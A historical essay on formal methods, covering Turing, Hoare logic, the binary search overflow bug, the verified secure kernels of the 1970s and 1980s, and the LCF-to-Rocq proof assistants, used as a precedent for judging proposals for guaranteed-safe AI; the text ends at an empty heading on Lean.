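# Byproducts of formal methods' unmet ambitions as a precedent for provable AI safety

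## What program proving promised and what guaranteed-safe AI promises

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying computer systems and for proving or checking facts about them. The field grew out of work between 1949 and 1969, when a handful of researchers proposed that programmers should prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, instead of running it on examples and fixing whatever goes wrong. For decades, a few small systems got full proofs while the industry went on testing ordinary software. The effort still produced type systems, static analysers, tools for checking chip designs and much else that engineers now use daily, mostly without proving any whole program correct.

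Some AI researchers have since made a similar proposal. They want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety, and they say the research would be worthwhile even if its most ambitious version fails. Program proving is the natural precedent for that second claim. Judging the claim requires knowing what program proving promised and why it delivered so little of that on time.

### Proof in place of debugging

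Alan Turing gave one of the earliest proofs of a program in June 1949, in a talk at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing began with the example of checking a long addition. Because of the carries, someone who has only the final total must check the whole sum at one sitting, but having the total of each column makes it possible to check the columns one at a time. Turing wanted programmers to supply the equivalent of column totals by making assertions about the machine's state at chosen points. His example routine computed a factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. To show that the routine stops, he named a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever.

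John McCarthy, better known as a founder of AI research, turned the idea into a programme. He laid the groundwork in a May 1961 talk, which he published in corrected form as *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation* (1962). In his note *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), he revisited a talk he had last given in 1962 and called debugging programs "a mathematical disgrace". He wrote that trying a program on examples is like verifying a theorem by substituting numbers, and that the programmer should instead write a proof for a computer to check.

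Robert Floyd rediscovered Turing's method in 1967. He attached an assertion to every arrow of a flowchart and worked out what each box must satisfy for the assertions to be consistent. He also saw that a machine could do much of the work if the programmer supplied assertions at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop. Floyd credited the underlying ideas to Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis. Perlis later argued against program proving, as discussed below.

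Two years later, Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* extended the method from flowcharts to program text. His notation joins an assertion P, a program Q and an assertion R. It means that if the precondition P is true before Q runs, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes.

Because nobody can follow every pass of a loop separately, Hoare's rule for loops requires a loop invariant, an assertion that each pass leaves true if it was true before. If the invariant holds at the start, it holds after any number of passes, and when the loop ends, its test has also failed. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. A remainder r starts at x and a quotient q at 0. While y is no greater than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) runs through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and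 (2, 3), and the equation holds each time. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so q is the quotient of x divided by y and r is the remainder.

Hoare's formal proof of this takes twelve lines, and he conceded that such proofs are "excessively tedious". It also doesn't show that the program terminates. If y = 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever, but the theorem is still true because it describes only what happens if the program finishes.

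Hoare still argued for the method on cost. He wrote that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and that errors found after release could cost even more. His audience was receptive. Haigh's *Assembling A Prehistory for Formal Methods* describes the disasters that overshadowed the 1968 NATO conference on software engineering, including an IBM time-sharing system that the company cancelled after reportedly putting a thousand programmers on it. But Hoare expected proofs of non-trivial programs to spread only after much more powerful proof techniques arrived, and he didn't expect them to be easy even then.

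### Binary search and the ladder of guarantees

Binary search finds a value, the key, in a sorted array. The program keeps two positions, low and high, looks at the element midway between them, and discards the half that cannot contain the key. It repeats this until it finds the key or has nothing left to search.

The precondition is that the array is sorted. The postcondition is that the program returns a position holding the key, or correctly reports that there is none. The invariant is that if the key is in the array, it lies between low and high. If the middle element is smaller than the key, everything to its left is also too small because the array is sorted, so moving low to just past the middle keeps the invariant true. If the middle element is larger, the same reasoning allows high to move to just before the middle. Each pass shrinks the range, so the loop must stop, and an empty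 range means the key is absent.

All of this depends on the midpoint lying between low and high. The usual line of code is `mid = (low + high) / 2`, and in ordinary arithmetic the average of two numbers does lie between them. But many programming languages store an integer in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. If a program is searching a very large array between positions 1,200,000,000 and 1,300,000,000, the sum should be 2,500,000,000, which does not fit. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,794,967,296, and the midpoint comes out as −897,483,648.

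A search that starts from position 0 can fail too. If the last position is 1,300,000,000 and the key is near the end, the third midpoint calculation overflows.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how this error came to light. Jon Bentley had proved the algorithm correct and then tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bloch's version, in Java's standard library, contained the same bug for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The error appears only with arrays of roughly a billion elements, which nobody had in the 1980s.

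The example separates several things that people may mean by a "correct" program:

| Guarantee | What it establishes for binary search | The version with (low + high) / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type correctness | Every operation receives the kind of value it expects | Holds |
| No overflow | Every arithmetic result fits in 32 bits | Fails |
| Index in range | The program never reads outside the array | Fails |
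| Full functional correctness | For every sorted array and every key, the program stops with the right answer | Fails |

The first three rows are partial guarantees, which are proofs of a limited property. They are easy to state because they don't require saying what a search is supposed to do. A program that always returned position 0 without searching would satisfy all three. McCarthy and Hoare wanted to prove full functional correctness, meaning that a program does everything its specification requires on every input.

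Customers have wanted partial guarantees from early on. In *Assertions*, Hoare recalled an Algol compiler for Elliott computers that checked every array access while the program ran. The checks slowed programs down considerably, but customers knew how often programs failed a check in production and told him they did not even want an option to remove them.

The rungs do not nest as neatly as the table suggests. One of Bloch's Java fixes lets the sum overflow, then halves it by treating its bits as an unsigned number, which gives the right midpoint. An overflow warning on that line would be accurate but useless. His C fix needed correcting in 2008 because the C standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined.

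Bloch concluded that a proof is not enough and that one must also test. Another lesson is that Bentley's reasoning was valid for unlimited integers, which the machine running the program did not have. Hoare had seen the problem in 1969, when he listed three ways a computer might treat overflow (stop, stick at the maximum, or wrap round) and warned that a proof holds only on a machine that satisfies the axioms chosen for it. Turing had met the same problem, since his factorial result had to stay below 2^40, a condition he said he had ignored. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre redoes Turing's proof with a modern tool, again over unlimited integers.

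The bug is easy to find once someone specifies the machine's arithmetic. SBV, a programming library, checks for such bugs with a solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers handle true/false variables, and SMT solvers also handle numbers, arrays and the like. An example in SBV's documentation models the line of code that computes the midpoint with 32-bit integers, and SBV reports the overflow.

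### Why full proofs stayed rare

Few useful programs have a one-sentence specification, as binary search does. Even tiny programs cause trouble. One example is leftpad, a function that pads text on the left until it reaches a given length. The newsletter Computer Things, whose author collects formally verified versions of leftpad, discusses another writer's argument that most of them, perhaps all, have bugs (*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, 2025).

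Someone must also find the invariants. The one for division looks obvious once written down, but without it nobody can prove the loop correct, even if the code is correct. Hoare expected real difficulty with jumps and pointers (variables that hold the address of other data), and systems software uses pointers heavily.

There is a proven limit to how much automation can help. *Constructive Methods in Program Verification* (1976) explained that no procedure can decide every formula of the logic verifiers use, so no mechanical verifier is guaranteed to accept each correct program and reject each incorrect one in finite time. The report added that the provers of the day tended to perform poorly on large or complex programs anyway.

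Practical tools therefore each give up something different. Static analysis examines a program's text for errors without running it. A sound static analysis tool never reports that a property holds when it can fail, but it will sometimes raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that cannot occur. Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a finite model for violations of a property, so the engineer has to produce a model small enough to search. A proof assistant gives up automatic proof search. People, or lately AI systems, write the proof, and a small trusted core called the kernel checks it.

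The remaining obstacle was labour. Davis and Schwartz (1977) judged that the essential difficulty still to overcome was "economic", because formal verification by existing techniques cost far too much. Programs also keep changing after someone has paid to verify them.

### The attack of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that these problems would persist and that program verification was "bound to fail". A proof, they wrote, is a message, and mathematicians come to believe a theorem as its author explains the proof at a blackboard, colleagues look for holes in it, referees read it, and others generalise it and use it elsewhere. Formal derivation plays almost no part in this process. They argued that program verifications are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to read, so they cannot gain people's confidence in the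 same way.

Their other arguments do not depend on boredom. People's wishes for a program are informal and its specification is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step. Real specifications are also huge and full of odd details. They reported that the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Comparing a program with its specification is useful only if the two are independent, but designers revise each in light of the other. Above all, they denied that success with textbook algorithms would add up to success with production systems, which consist largely of patches, user interfaces and error messages. A one-line change might invalidate a proof, and they saw no reason to expect the second proof to be easier than the first.

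De Millo, Lipton and Perlis allowed, for the sake of argument, that someone might build an automatic verifier. They argued that a programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would still not know within what limits the program works or what happens beyond them. They then predicted that the message would never come for real programs.

The dispute over the paper has continued. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reported that a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis had wanted it kept out of a collection of classics because it was, as the title says, a polemical overreach. In June 2021 De Millo and Lipton held what was billed as a debate on the paper, and Computational Complexity's *I went to the ``debate'' about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) judged that its points had held up. That is weak evidence, since both debaters had co-written the paper and the moderator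 agreed with them. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, published a reply in March 2025.

The claim about reading is the easiest to answer. If a kernel checks the proof, people only need to read the specification and trust the kernel. Binary search is evidence against the social process, because Bentley's argument was short, clear and widely taught, yet its readers missed the bug for two decades. A solver finds the bug mechanically, but only after someone has specified that integers have 32 bits. De Millo and colleagues pointed to this informal step, and no checker removes it.

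Their prediction about "VERIFIED" has failed, first with seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof, and now with the large proofs about real software that AI systems write. These AI-written proofs also weaken the objection from change, which was about the effort of redoing a proof when the program changes.

Hoare asked in 1996 how software had become so reliable without proof, but he did not give up the ambition of proving programs correct. In 2003 he proposed, as a grand challenge for computing research, a "verifying compiler" that would use automated reasoning to check the correctness of the programs it compiled. McCarthy had the same idea some forty years earlier, and it was still a goal.

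### The promise of guaranteed-safe AI

The AI proposal took its present name from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper. The paper defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, and it requires three components to produce that guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

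Guaranteed-safe AI closely parallels Hoare's method. The safety specification corresponds to the postcondition, and the world model corresponds to the precondition and the axioms of machine arithmetic. In its most modest form, guaranteed-safe AI is program proving. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates code from one language to another and proves the two versions equivalent. Another example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The most ambitious example is an agent that proposes ways of stabilising the climate, which needs a world model that covers the climate itself.

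Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component. Their scale for specifications runs from no specification to one that encodes everything humans might want in every context. Their scale for verifiers runs from level 0 to level 10, and they count only the top three levels as giving strong guarantees. Ordinary testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, rank well below those levels.

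An obvious objection to guaranteed-safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model. Its proponents answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a hundred steps and an ε of one in a thousand, that is about 90 per cent. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The second answer is fair, but writing an assumption down helps only if somebody then checks it against the real system. Hoare wrote down the assumption about overflow in 1969, and programmers still reasoned with unlimited integers for decades. Checking is harder when the system includes people.

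Tegmark and Omohundro had gone further a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They called proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level ability in every area). In their design, powerful hardware would run only programs that carried a machine-checkable proof of compliance with agreed rules. This is attractive because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is very hard; they cite a checker of about 300 lines. However intelligent a system becomes, they argue, it cannot prove a falsehood.

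That last point is right about theorems, but it needs a qualification when applied to actions, because a valid proof based on a false description of the world can still allow a harmful action. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. They take a milder position, that the approach "may be necessary" and belongs in a portfolio with testing and other methods.

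Both papers also describe goals short of their main aim. Tegmark and Omohundro list secure privacy protocols and computers that nobody can get into without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "quick partial successes" such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and AI hardware that works only in permitted places. They say these may be feasible and useful even if the most ambitious proposals are not. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funder where Dalrymple worked, has since moved its programme towards such uses.

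### The argument from precedent

A research programme's fallback payoff is the value it yields if it misses its main aim. For formal methods, that payoff consists of byproducts, meaning useful tools, ideas and practices that came from trying to prove software correct but were not the stated aim. The argument that guaranteed-safe AI also has a good fallback payoff runs as follows.

1. From the 1960s on, researchers tried to make full proof of ordinary software routine, and for decades they achieved it only for a few small systems.
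2. Over the same period their field produced byproducts that industry came to use widely.
3. The pursuit of full proof was a cause of those byproducts, which would otherwise have come later, or in worse form, or not at all.
4. Guaranteed-safe AI resembles formal methods in the respects that made the byproducts possible.
5. Its byproducts would reach practice early enough, and bear closely enough on the dangers of AI, to matter.
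6. Guaranteed-safe AI research is therefore likely to be worth its cost even if nobody ever proves a powerful AI system safe.

The first two premises are documented, although AI-written proofs mean that the first now describes a long delay rather than a continuing failure. The third is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A list of successful tools cannot establish it, because engineers might have built many of them without wanting to prove whole programs correct. The fourth depends on how closely a specification for a program resembles one for an AI system's effects on the world. On the fifth, the precedent could even count against the research, because a tool that takes thirty years to reach practice is a success in the history of software but may be useless against a danger ten years away.

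Four questions about each byproduct bear on these premises: what the researchers hoped for; what they delivered, and with which guarantee; how long the lag was between an idea's first publication and its routine use in industry; and how directly the result came from the original ambition. A tool may have come straight out of an attempt at full proof, or its builders may have borrowed a single idea from such an attempt. If it developed separately, among engineers who only wanted to find bugs, it does not support the third premise, however useful it became.

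## Verified secure operating systems of the 1970s and 1980s

The US military was the first big customer for program proving. From the early 1970s, its agencies paid for operating systems that were supposed to come with a proof of security. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes security as the leading early field for formal verification, especially in the United States. The direct results were poor. None of the five best-known projects ended with a proof of its complete code, and the first to earn the government's top security rating sold fewer than thirty copies in its original version.

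### A kernel small enough to prove

The military's security problem began with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once and so put their programs and data in the same memory. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command. Most of its flights were unclassified, but the same aircraft and crews occasionally flew secret missions. The command wanted staff without security clearance to use the mainframe that held records of both.

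In 1972 an Air Force panel led by the consultant James Anderson concluded that no existing system could safely be shared by users with different security clearances. It estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year and proposed an $8 million research programme. Teams hired to break into existing systems had always succeeded, even after expensive repairs. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that evaluators found significant holes even in Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security in mind and more secure than its contemporaries. A failed break-in would have shown little, since the attackers might have lacked imagination. A proof would also cover attacks nobody had thought of.

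An entire operating system was far too large to verify. Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel, therefore proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access to data, resists tampering, and is small enough to analyse completely. Its software part is the security kernel, which runs directly on the hardware beneath the rest of the operating system. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) If the security kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere may crash the machine but should not leak secrets. The Mitre Corporation built a demonstration version with about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions.

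### Defining security

A proof also needed a specification, and most projects took theirs from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at Mitre. In their model, every program and file has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. Their first rule, "no read up", stops a program from reading files above its own level. The second, "no write down", guards against Trojan horses, programs that do a useful job while secretly copying data. A program may read file *a* while writing to file *b* only if level(*a*) ≤ level(*b*), so a Trojan horse reading top-secret data cannot copy it to a file at a lower level.

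Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change of state obeys the rules, it stays secure. The reasoning is the same as for Hoare's loop invariant. An evaluator only has to check that each kind of request keeps the state secure, without having to imagine attacks.

The Bell-LaPadula model's definition of security turned out to have gaps. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described "System Z", which responds to any request by lowering everything to the lowest security level. Nobody can then read up or write down, so the model's security theorem holds, but everyone can read every secret. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, it is controversial whether this refutes the model. The example does show that a system can satisfy rules about reading and writing by changing the security labels instead of protecting the information.

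Practical systems also needed exceptions to the rules. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for printing, must read top-secret files, but the "no write down" rule then forbids it to send anything to an unclassified printer. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects", each of which needed its own proof. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) reviewed the difficulties of verifying kernel-based systems and proposed thinking of them as distributed systems, secured partly by physically separating their components.

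Covert channels were harder to deal with. Suppose a top-secret program opens an unclassified file for reading, and the system locks the file while it is open. If an uncleared program tries to write to the file, the system refuses. By opening and closing the file, the first program can send data to the second, one bit at a time, without either program breaking a Bell–LaPadula rule. Designers could close many such channels, but often only by slowing the system down for everyone. One team, working on a kernel for IBM's System/370, settled for limiting them to "acceptable bandwidths".

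In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI offered a definition of security that covers these channels. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. A system passes if, for any sequence of commands, deleting the secret users' commands and running the rest leaves the uncleared users' results unchanged. The file lock fails this test because the uncleared program's write would have gone through if the secret program's reads had been deleted. Critics replied that such a strict rule worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

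### Three research systems

SRI's Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which the National Security Agency (NSA) funded from 1973, was the most ambitious attempt because it covered a whole operating system. In *PSOS Revisited*, Neumann and Feiertag describe a design in 17 layers, each formally specified and implemented in terms of the ones below.

The bottom layer consists of capabilities, which are tokens that each name an object, such as a file, and list what the holder may do with it. A program can reach an object only by presenting a capability for it. The hardware marks each capability with a tag bit that software cannot alter, and only two instructions produce capabilities. One creates a capability for a new object, and the other copies an existing capability with the same rights or fewer. A proof that the design prevents forgery therefore has to cover only these two instructions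 and the protection of the tag bit. A proof for a real machine must also cover its circuits.

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was never built, but its specification filled 400 pages. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the team did a good deal of work on proving the specification consistent with the security model and some on the code. But Neumann and Feiertag, who led the design, mention only simple illustrative proofs and say it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system. The project's 1980 report suggested that the initials might stand for "potentially secure operating system".

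Researchers at the University of California at Los Angeles, funded by the defence research agency ARPA, wrote a kernel for running Unix securely on a PDP-11 minicomputer and concentrated on verifying its low-level code. They verified 35 to 40 per cent of the kernel and said that verifying the rest was feasible given enough resources, but they never finished.

KSOS, the Kernelized Secure Operating System, was Ford Aerospace's attempt to build a kernel and multilevel security into Unix for practical use. Its developers adopted SRI's specification method and used an SRI tool to check the design for forbidden information flows. They got only as far as analysing what a proof of the code would require. Defence officials named KSOS in 1982 as a candidate for their highest security rating, but it had not received that rating by 1990.

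Code proof was possible for smaller programs. Researchers at the University of Texas built a verifier called Gypsy, which one project used to verify the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines. Highly trained specialists verified two to six lines per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of these specialists in the world. At that rate, one specialist would have needed between 1,700 and 5,000 working days to verify a kernel of 10,000 lines.

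### The Orange Book settles for proofs of designs

By the late 1970s the Pentagon was moving from commissioning secure systems to publishing criteria and rating the products that computer companies chose to submit. The criteria appeared in August 1983 and became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of their cover. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, remembers earlier drafts as powder blue, white and a sickly olive green.

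| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | 1 |
| C2 | The same, with auditing | 32 |
| B1 | Compulsory security labels | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

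The counts, which come from Lipner's table of results, include repeat evaluations of new versions and some networks and databases.

For class A1 a developer had to use a government-endorsed verification tool, together with informal arguments, to show that the system's specification was consistent with its security model. The developer didn't have to prove that the program matched the specification. Early drafts included a class A2 that required such a proof, but the tools of the day couldn't handle kernel-sized programs, and the final version left A2 out.

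Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built the prover behind SRI's early work, called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". They objected most to projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification that was checked for security. Peter Neumann, who led PSOS, thought design proofs were sensible. He believed that a proof of the code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that the quick benefit comes from trying to prove a design and discovering that it is no good. Boyer and Moore were right about what an A1 rating guaranteed, but Neumann was already describing how to use the same mathematics to find flaws.

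The System Development Corporation's experience supports both sides. In its early projects, the specification and the code "were in a race to finish, and code won", and the formal team then wrote its specification from the finished program. On Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, the company trained each team in the other's methods and made the formal specialists read the code, and they found problems early. Blacker earned its A1 rating in 1991, after a five-year evaluation.

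### SCOMP, the VAX kernel and the missing customers

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) began as a front end for Multics and grew into a small Unix-like system. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of Pascal, with another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside it. In 1985 it became the first system rated A1. The proof covered the design. The tools were so slow and limited that the team had to do much of the analysis by hand.

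SCOMP never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 per cent larger than for a B3 one. This estimate is one of the few pieces of direct evidence from the period of how much customers valued a proof. Honeywell then gave up the formal work and aimed for B3.

Digital Equipment Corporation went further, spending its own money on a security kernel for VAX computers. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the kernel as a virtual machine monitor, a layer that lets several operating systems share one machine. The developers kept their computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory. They wrote almost 50,000 executable statements but never completed the formal specification, which would have run to more than 12,000 lines. Even the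 design proof was therefore unfinished, although the team was confident of an A1 rating.

The project started in 1981 and had a working prototype in 1984, but full trials at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The trials went well, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990. By then the computers it ran on were slow and expensive compared with newer VAX models. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard local network, and prospective customers complained. Many of them were also moving from shared machines to individual workstations. US export rules would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies.

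Steven Lipner, the manager who decided to cancel the project, has said that the market was too small to recover the cost of further work. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Lipner had an interest in defending the cancellation, but Honeywell's sales support his account.

Years of development and evaluation made secure systems expensive and out of date. Government buyers who had asked for strong security therefore waived the requirement and bought newer systems, and the low sales raised prices further. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, likewise says that the government market was far too small to influence successful vendors. Banks cared about security, but they worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about disclosure, and had no use for military classifications.

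Proof was only partly responsible for this. Ethernet, export licences and the arrival of workstations would have hurt the VAX kernel even if its developers had not used formal methods. But proof was slow, and it was tied to a security model that few buyers outside the military wanted. The seL4 project later achieved the original goal of proving a kernel's code correct.

### What outlived the systems

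Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's costs outweighed its benefits, and that it led researchers into "blind alleys," including formal models of military security. He also reports that in the late 1990s evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones. This is little evidence about the value of formal proof, because most of the evaluated products had ratings that didn't require it.

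Some of the products and ideas lasted. BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of SCOMP in 2014. The PSOS studies led to further Honeywell projects that used type enforcement, in which the system assigns types to programs and data and permits only listed combinations. Type enforcement is also central to SELinux, an NSA extension of Linux. Google was building SELinux into Android phones by 2014, although Lipner thought that year that such controls had few users outside national security. The concepts of noninterference and covert channels gave researchers precise ways to describe leaks, and neither concept depends on military classifications.

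Government money also paid for work on theorem provers. SRI's method for specifying PSOS evolved into PVS, a general-purpose proof assistant. Boyer worked on PSOS, and the tool that searched designs for forbidden information flows used the prover he had developed with Moore. Its successor, ACL2, was later used on processor designs. Boyer and Moore had begun their prover in Edinburgh before the security projects, so military funding sped up its development but did not start it. Government support could also do harm. Stephen Walker, who ran the Pentagon's computer security initiative, complained that the NSA made developers spend their energy converting endorsed tools to run on Multics, just as everyone else was moving to smaller machines, and then restricted who could use the tools.

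Capabilities took the longest to return. In *Capabilities Revisited* (2010), Neumann and Watson announced that SRI and Cambridge had begun building a new capability-based system together. That work produced CHERI, a set of extensions for ordinary processors. A CHERI pointer is a capability that carries the limits of the memory it may reach and a list of permitted operations, and a hidden tag prevents forgery, much as in PSOS. If a binary search written in C computed the midpoint −897,483,648, a CHERI processor would stop the program when it tried to read outside the array. The processor thus enforces the "index in range" guarantee while the program runs, without a proof about the search.

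Neumann worked on both PSOS and CHERI, and both use tagged, unforgeable capabilities. CHERI's other ancestors include capability machines that came before PSOS, one of them at Cambridge. Arm supplied researchers with a prototype CHERI processor, Morello, in 2022, more than four decades after the PSOS design. In 2025 small firms were preparing to sell CHERI microcontrollers, and the body that maintains the open RISC-V instruction set was working on a standard version of CHERI, but the processors in ordinary phones, laptops and servers still lacked it.

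## Proof assistants from LCF to Lean

The provers behind the security projects searched for proofs largely by themselves. In 1972 Robin Milner, then at Stanford, built a program that left most of the searching to its user and checked every step. He wanted to reason about programs, and people later used descendants of his system to verify some important programs. But much of the tools' effect was first on the design of programming languages and then on mathematics, where AI systems now use them to settle open problems.

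### A protected type for theorems

Milner's system was called LCF, after the Logic for Computable Functions that Dana Scott had devised in 1969 for proving facts about recursive programs. Gordon recalls in *From LCF to HOL* that an early case study was a correctness proof for a method of compiling a simple language. Stanford LCF stored every proof in full, so the computer's memory limited the length of proofs. Users also could not easily add to its fixed set of proof commands.

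Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and set out to fix both problems. To save memory, the new system kept only the theorems and discarded the proof steps. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard erasing the start of a proof to make room for the end. Without a stored proof to inspect, the system needed another way to stop a faulty proof command from declaring a false formula to be a theorem.

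Milner made theorems an abstract data type. In a language with strict type checking, a programmer can define a new type, here `thm`, and allow only a few listed functions to create values of that type. In LCF those functions are the rules of inference, and the only ready-made theorems are the axioms. Together they form the kernel. Here is a simplified kernel in Standard ML, a later form of LCF's own language, with a single rule, modus ponens, which derives q from "p implies q" and p.

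```
abstype thm = Thm of formula
with
  fun mp (Thm (Implies (p, q))) (Thm r) =
        if r = p then Thm q else raise NoMatch
    | mp _ _ = raise NoMatch
end
```

`Thm` turns a formula into a theorem. The function `mp` takes two theorems and checks that the first has the form "p implies q" and the second is exactly p. If so, it returns q as a theorem; otherwise it fails. For example, given "low ≤ high implies low ≤ mid" and "low ≤ high", it returns "low ≤ mid". Code outside the block cannot use `Thm`, so a program that applies it to "0 = 1" there will not compile. A real kernel has more rules, and its theorems also include their assumptions.

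A proof-search program may have 100,000 lines full of bugs and guesswork, and it may run forever or prove something useless. But it can only obtain a value of type `thm` by starting from axioms and calling the kernel's functions. If the axioms are true and each rule preserves truth, the result is true however badly the search program works. The group wrote in the preface to its 1979 book that "all values of type thm must be theorems" (quoted in Paulson, 2012, *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle*).

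Every theorem then depends on the kernel being correct. If its programmer had left out the test `r = p`, `mp` would derive q from "p implies q" and any unrelated theorem. Users must also trust the compiler that enforces the type and the interface that displays the theorems. Gordon gives the example of an interface that swaps "true" and "false" on input and swaps them back on the screen. Kernel errors have occurred in practice. Two users of HOL, a successor to LCF, independently noticed that its rules for making definitions could introduce contradictions, although the rules had seemed "obviously correct". Extra conditions fixed the problem, and the developers then had a mathematician, Andrew Pitts, prove on paper that the corrected rules were safe.

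### ML becomes a language of its own

Milner's group designed ML, short for Meta Language, so that LCF's users could write their own proof commands. Each of its main features served a purpose in the prover. Strict types prevented users' commands from creating a theorem without proving it. A tactic is a function that breaks a goal into simpler goals, and ML let functions take other functions as arguments so that tactics would be easier to combine. Because a tactic often does not apply, ML also let programs catch a failure and try something else.

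MacQueen, Harper and Reppy, in *The History of Standard ML*, trace ML's basic framework to ISWIM, a language Peter Landin designed in the mid-1960s. They quote Milner as claiming "perhaps two new features" for ML: its handling of failure, and a type system that let one function work on many types of data without giving up the compiler's checks.

At first only LCF users had ML. Luca Cardelli, a graduate student at Edinburgh, then wrote a compiler for a standalone version. In 1983 a group began to design Standard ML, whose formal definition appeared in 1990. In France, Gérard Huet's group had been improving LCF's version of ML and went on to develop Caml, the forerunner of OCaml. Microsoft's F# belongs to the same family, and MacQueen and colleagues list Haskell and Scala among the languages Standard ML influenced. Programmers used Standard ML mostly for compilers and proof assistants, but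 it had less expected uses too, such as a tool at AT&T for writing safe database transactions in telephone switches.

ML is good evidence that the pursuit of proof caused a useful byproduct, because its designers can say which feature the prover needed and why. But a similar language might have appeared soon anyway without LCF, since another Edinburgh group designed HOPE at about the same time. HOPE shared ML's flexible types and contributed the data types that became one of Standard ML's best-known features.

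### HOL, Isabelle and Rocq

Lawrence Paulson finished Cambridge LCF, an improved version of LCF, around 1985. Paulson (2022) writes in *Memories* that the theory underneath it was by then "dead as a doornail". Other researchers kept the program and replaced its logic.

Mike Gordon wanted to verify hardware. He described the signal on a wire as a function from time to values, which called for higher-order logic, where statements can range over functions. His system, HOL, reused so much of LCF that he chose one of HOL's basic rules because efficient code for it already existed. HOL reached a stable release in 1988. Gordon thinks Tom Melham's package for defining recursive data types, such as lists and trees, probably turned HOL into a general-purpose tool. The package derives the induction principle for each new type from the existing rules, so the kernel does not need to grow.

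Paulson meant Isabelle, which dates from 1986, to support many logics with one kernel. Its version of higher-order logic, Isabelle/HOL, followed in 1993, according to the timeline in *Isabelle CADE 25 history* (2015).

Huet used Cambridge LCF for early experiments that led to Coq, now called Rocq. Like Automath, a language for mathematics that Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967, Rocq treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. As in LCF, users don't have to trust the program that searches for a proof, because the kernel checks the result. But Rocq also keeps the finished proof, so other people can recheck it with a different program.

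Engineers used Rocq and Isabelle for the first full proofs of a realistic compiler and an operating-system kernel. Mathematicians also used them, with great effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (zoep, 2026) puts Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem at about 60,000 lines of Rocq. Formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, took six years and about 150,000 lines.

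### Lean, mathlib and AI mathematicians

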